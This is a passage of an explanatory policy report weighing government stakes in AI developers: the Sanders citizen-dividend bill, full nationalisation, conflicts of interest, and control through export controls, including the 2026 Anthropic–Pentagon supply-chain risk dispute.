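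Roll Call reports that the fund could not sell its shares and that Sanders expects the money to come from dividends. If dividends fell short, Congress would have to pay people less, find the money elsewhere or push the companies to pay out more. When reporters asked Sanders what would happen if the companies made no profit, he said that Americans could not lose money on shares they got for free. They would have paid nothing for the shares, but a family that had come to rely on $4,000 a year would lose that income if the payments stopped.

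Alaska's experience suggests how voters might react to a cut in their dividend. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker roughly halved the state's payment to residents because the state was short of money. Two years later Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising to restore the full dividend and pay back what residents had missed. Other issues played a part in that election, but the dividend has been one of the main subjects of Alaskan politics ever since. It fell from $3,284 a person in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025.

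A citizen dividend from AI would probably make voters care more about the whole industry than about any one company. Half of OpenAI would be worth $426 billion, or about 6% of the fund, and would provide around $63 of each person's annual payment. If a delayed model cut OpenAI's value by 10%, each person would lose about $6 a year, so few voters would object. If new safety rules cut the value of all the companies by 30%, a family of four would lose more than $1,200 a year.

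This effect could begin long before the companies make large profits, because the bill ties the payment to share prices. Saudi Arabia's government already depends on one company's dividends, and a citizen dividend would make every household depend on the companies in a similar but milder way.

### Full nationalisation

A government that owned an AI developer outright could appoint its managers, decide when to release its models and keep all the profit. Charles Jennings, a former head of an AI company, called for this in Politico in 2023, arguing that nationalisation was the only way to control AI. The security expert Bruce Schneier also advocates public ownership and has long called for "public AI", meaning models that are accountable to voters and not just to the market. A government could also own AI by building its own models, which would avoid a takeover but leave private developers racing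 each other.

The strongest argument for a takeover is that it would remove private shareholders. Nobody outside the government would profit from an early release, and the company would not have to impress investors before its next funding round. The government could also share safety research among the developers it owned and stop them from duplicating work.

Nationalising AI companies would be very expensive. The Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property. At the valuations behind Deutscher's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic together were worth about $1.8 trillion in July 2026, roughly as much as the federal deficit in 2025. The government would then have to fund the companies every year. Investment in AI in the United States was close to $600 billion in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. The nationalised developers would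 need only part of that, but they would have to compete for it with defence and health care. A company that had to ask Congress for tens of billions of dollars each year would have good reason to show it impressive new products.

A president probably could not nationalise the companies alone. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. As of December 2026, no bill for a full takeover of the leading developers appears to have advanced in Congress.

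Taking over the company also does not guarantee that its staff will stay. In November 2023, OpenAI's board, which had full legal authority over the company, dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board reinstated him within five days. A government would own the computers and the trained models, but employees would still hold much of the knowledge needed to build the next model. If many employees refused to work for the state, the takeover could unintentionally slow American AI development. The company could also lose the people who know how to test its models.

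### The case for public control, and the objections

Sanders argues that Americans must be able to slow AI down, and that a few billionaires now make the decisions. He told reporters that Altman's version of public ownership lacks "the ability to stand up and say no". A public owner could consider lost jobs or a serious accident, which would mostly harm people who own no shares in the company.

The argument is strongest when one owner controls all the competitors and can tell them all to wait, much as China's government made its three state telecoms drop roaming charges together.

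The Sanders bill largely prevents the commission from getting AI companies to delay releases together. The commission may not use its votes in competing companies in a way that coordinates how they compete, or has that effect. This sensibly protects customers, since a common owner could otherwise raise prices everywhere. It would also make a joint delay legally risky, because AI companies compete partly on release timing. The commission could still slow down one company at a time, but each would fear falling behind the others. If Sanders wants the fund to slow down the industry, the bill needs an exception for safety.

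Critics, in Tech Policy Press and elsewhere, also expect a state that profits from AI to regulate it less strictly. The Financial Express' *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms* quotes Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, who fears that after a deal like Intel's the government would focus on making sure "its investment pays off" and lose sight of the public interest. Axios argues that a government with shares in OpenAI would have a financial interest in any decision to hold back one of the company's models. The studies of American power plants and water utilities give this worry some support, though the differences they found were small.

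The change in incentive would depend on the size of the stake. The federal government already takes 21% of company profits in tax, so it receives $21 of each extra $100 of taxable profit. If the company paid out the remaining $79, a 5% stake would bring in about $4 more and a 50% stake $39.50 more. On this measure, the OpenAI proposal would raise the government's interest in AI profits by about a fifth, while the Sanders bill would almost triple it. This comparison leaves out changes in share value, which make even a small stake different from a tax. An unprofitable company pays no income tax, but its shares can gain or lose billions of dollars in a day, and the news will report it.

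Others, including the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, object to political control. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* argues that putting the federal government in the boardroom would create perverse incentives. It also says the $200 million threshold would probably cover many companies besides the industry's leaders. Directors chosen through a political process might block a data centre in a marginal district, protect jobs that AI could do more cheaply, or push for a release that made the president look good.

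The Intel stake has raised a more personal conflict of interest. Fortune reports that accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026, months after the government's investment had sharply raised the share price. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says the president's children manage the assets. The Sanders bill would bar commissioners and their families from owning shares in the companies they oversee, but the ban would not cover the president, who nominates the commissioners.

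David Sherman of io.net, a cloud computing network, told Axios that a stake in only one company would give that company "a government stamp of approval" and hurt competition. Some investors suspected that OpenAI mainly wanted to please the administration. Altman's plan for equal contributions from all the leading developers would reduce favouritism, but the government would still have a reason to prefer them to smaller rivals.

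### Control without ownership

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis argued in *Soft Nationalization* (2024) that the US government is unlikely to nationalise AI companies because it doesn't need to. They expect officials to gain control gradually as AI becomes more important to national security, using contracts, security requirements, export rules and similar powers. The companies would remain privately owned, but the government would decide more and more of what they may do.

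Events in June 2026 fit this prediction well. The government applied export controls to an AI model for the first time, and Anthropic had to disable Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide for most of the month, according to Tom's Hardware. Late that month, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lutnick had reportedly warned Altman not to release it without approval. The government owned no shares in either company, yet it restricted their products more visibly than any of the state owners in China had restricted their own companies' products.

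The government can already slow AI down with export controls, which weakens the case for buying shares for that purpose. But export controls are imprecise, and a new administration can drop them quickly. A government-appointed director can ask to see test results months before a release, when there is still time to fix the model.

A government can also use such powers to make a developer less cautious, as a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon showed earlier in 2026. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon refused to accept any restrictions. In February it threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private companies' production for national defence. It then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which limits military contractors' use of Claude,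 and Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products.

Anthropic challenged its designations as a supply chain risk in court. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

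The Pentagon can reasonably say that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how to defend the country, and Anthropic can reply that a company should be free to refuse work it considers dangerous. Whoever is right, the dispute shows that what a government wants from an AI developer can vary by department and subject. In February officials wanted fewer limits on Claude, and in June they wanted its newest versions switched off.

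Owning Anthropic would have given the government more power over the company than it had as a customer. Anthropic lost government business, but it kept its restrictions and could challenge the designation in court because the Pentagon could not dismiss the company's managers. If the government had controlled the board, it could have replaced the chief executive with someone willing to sign the contract.
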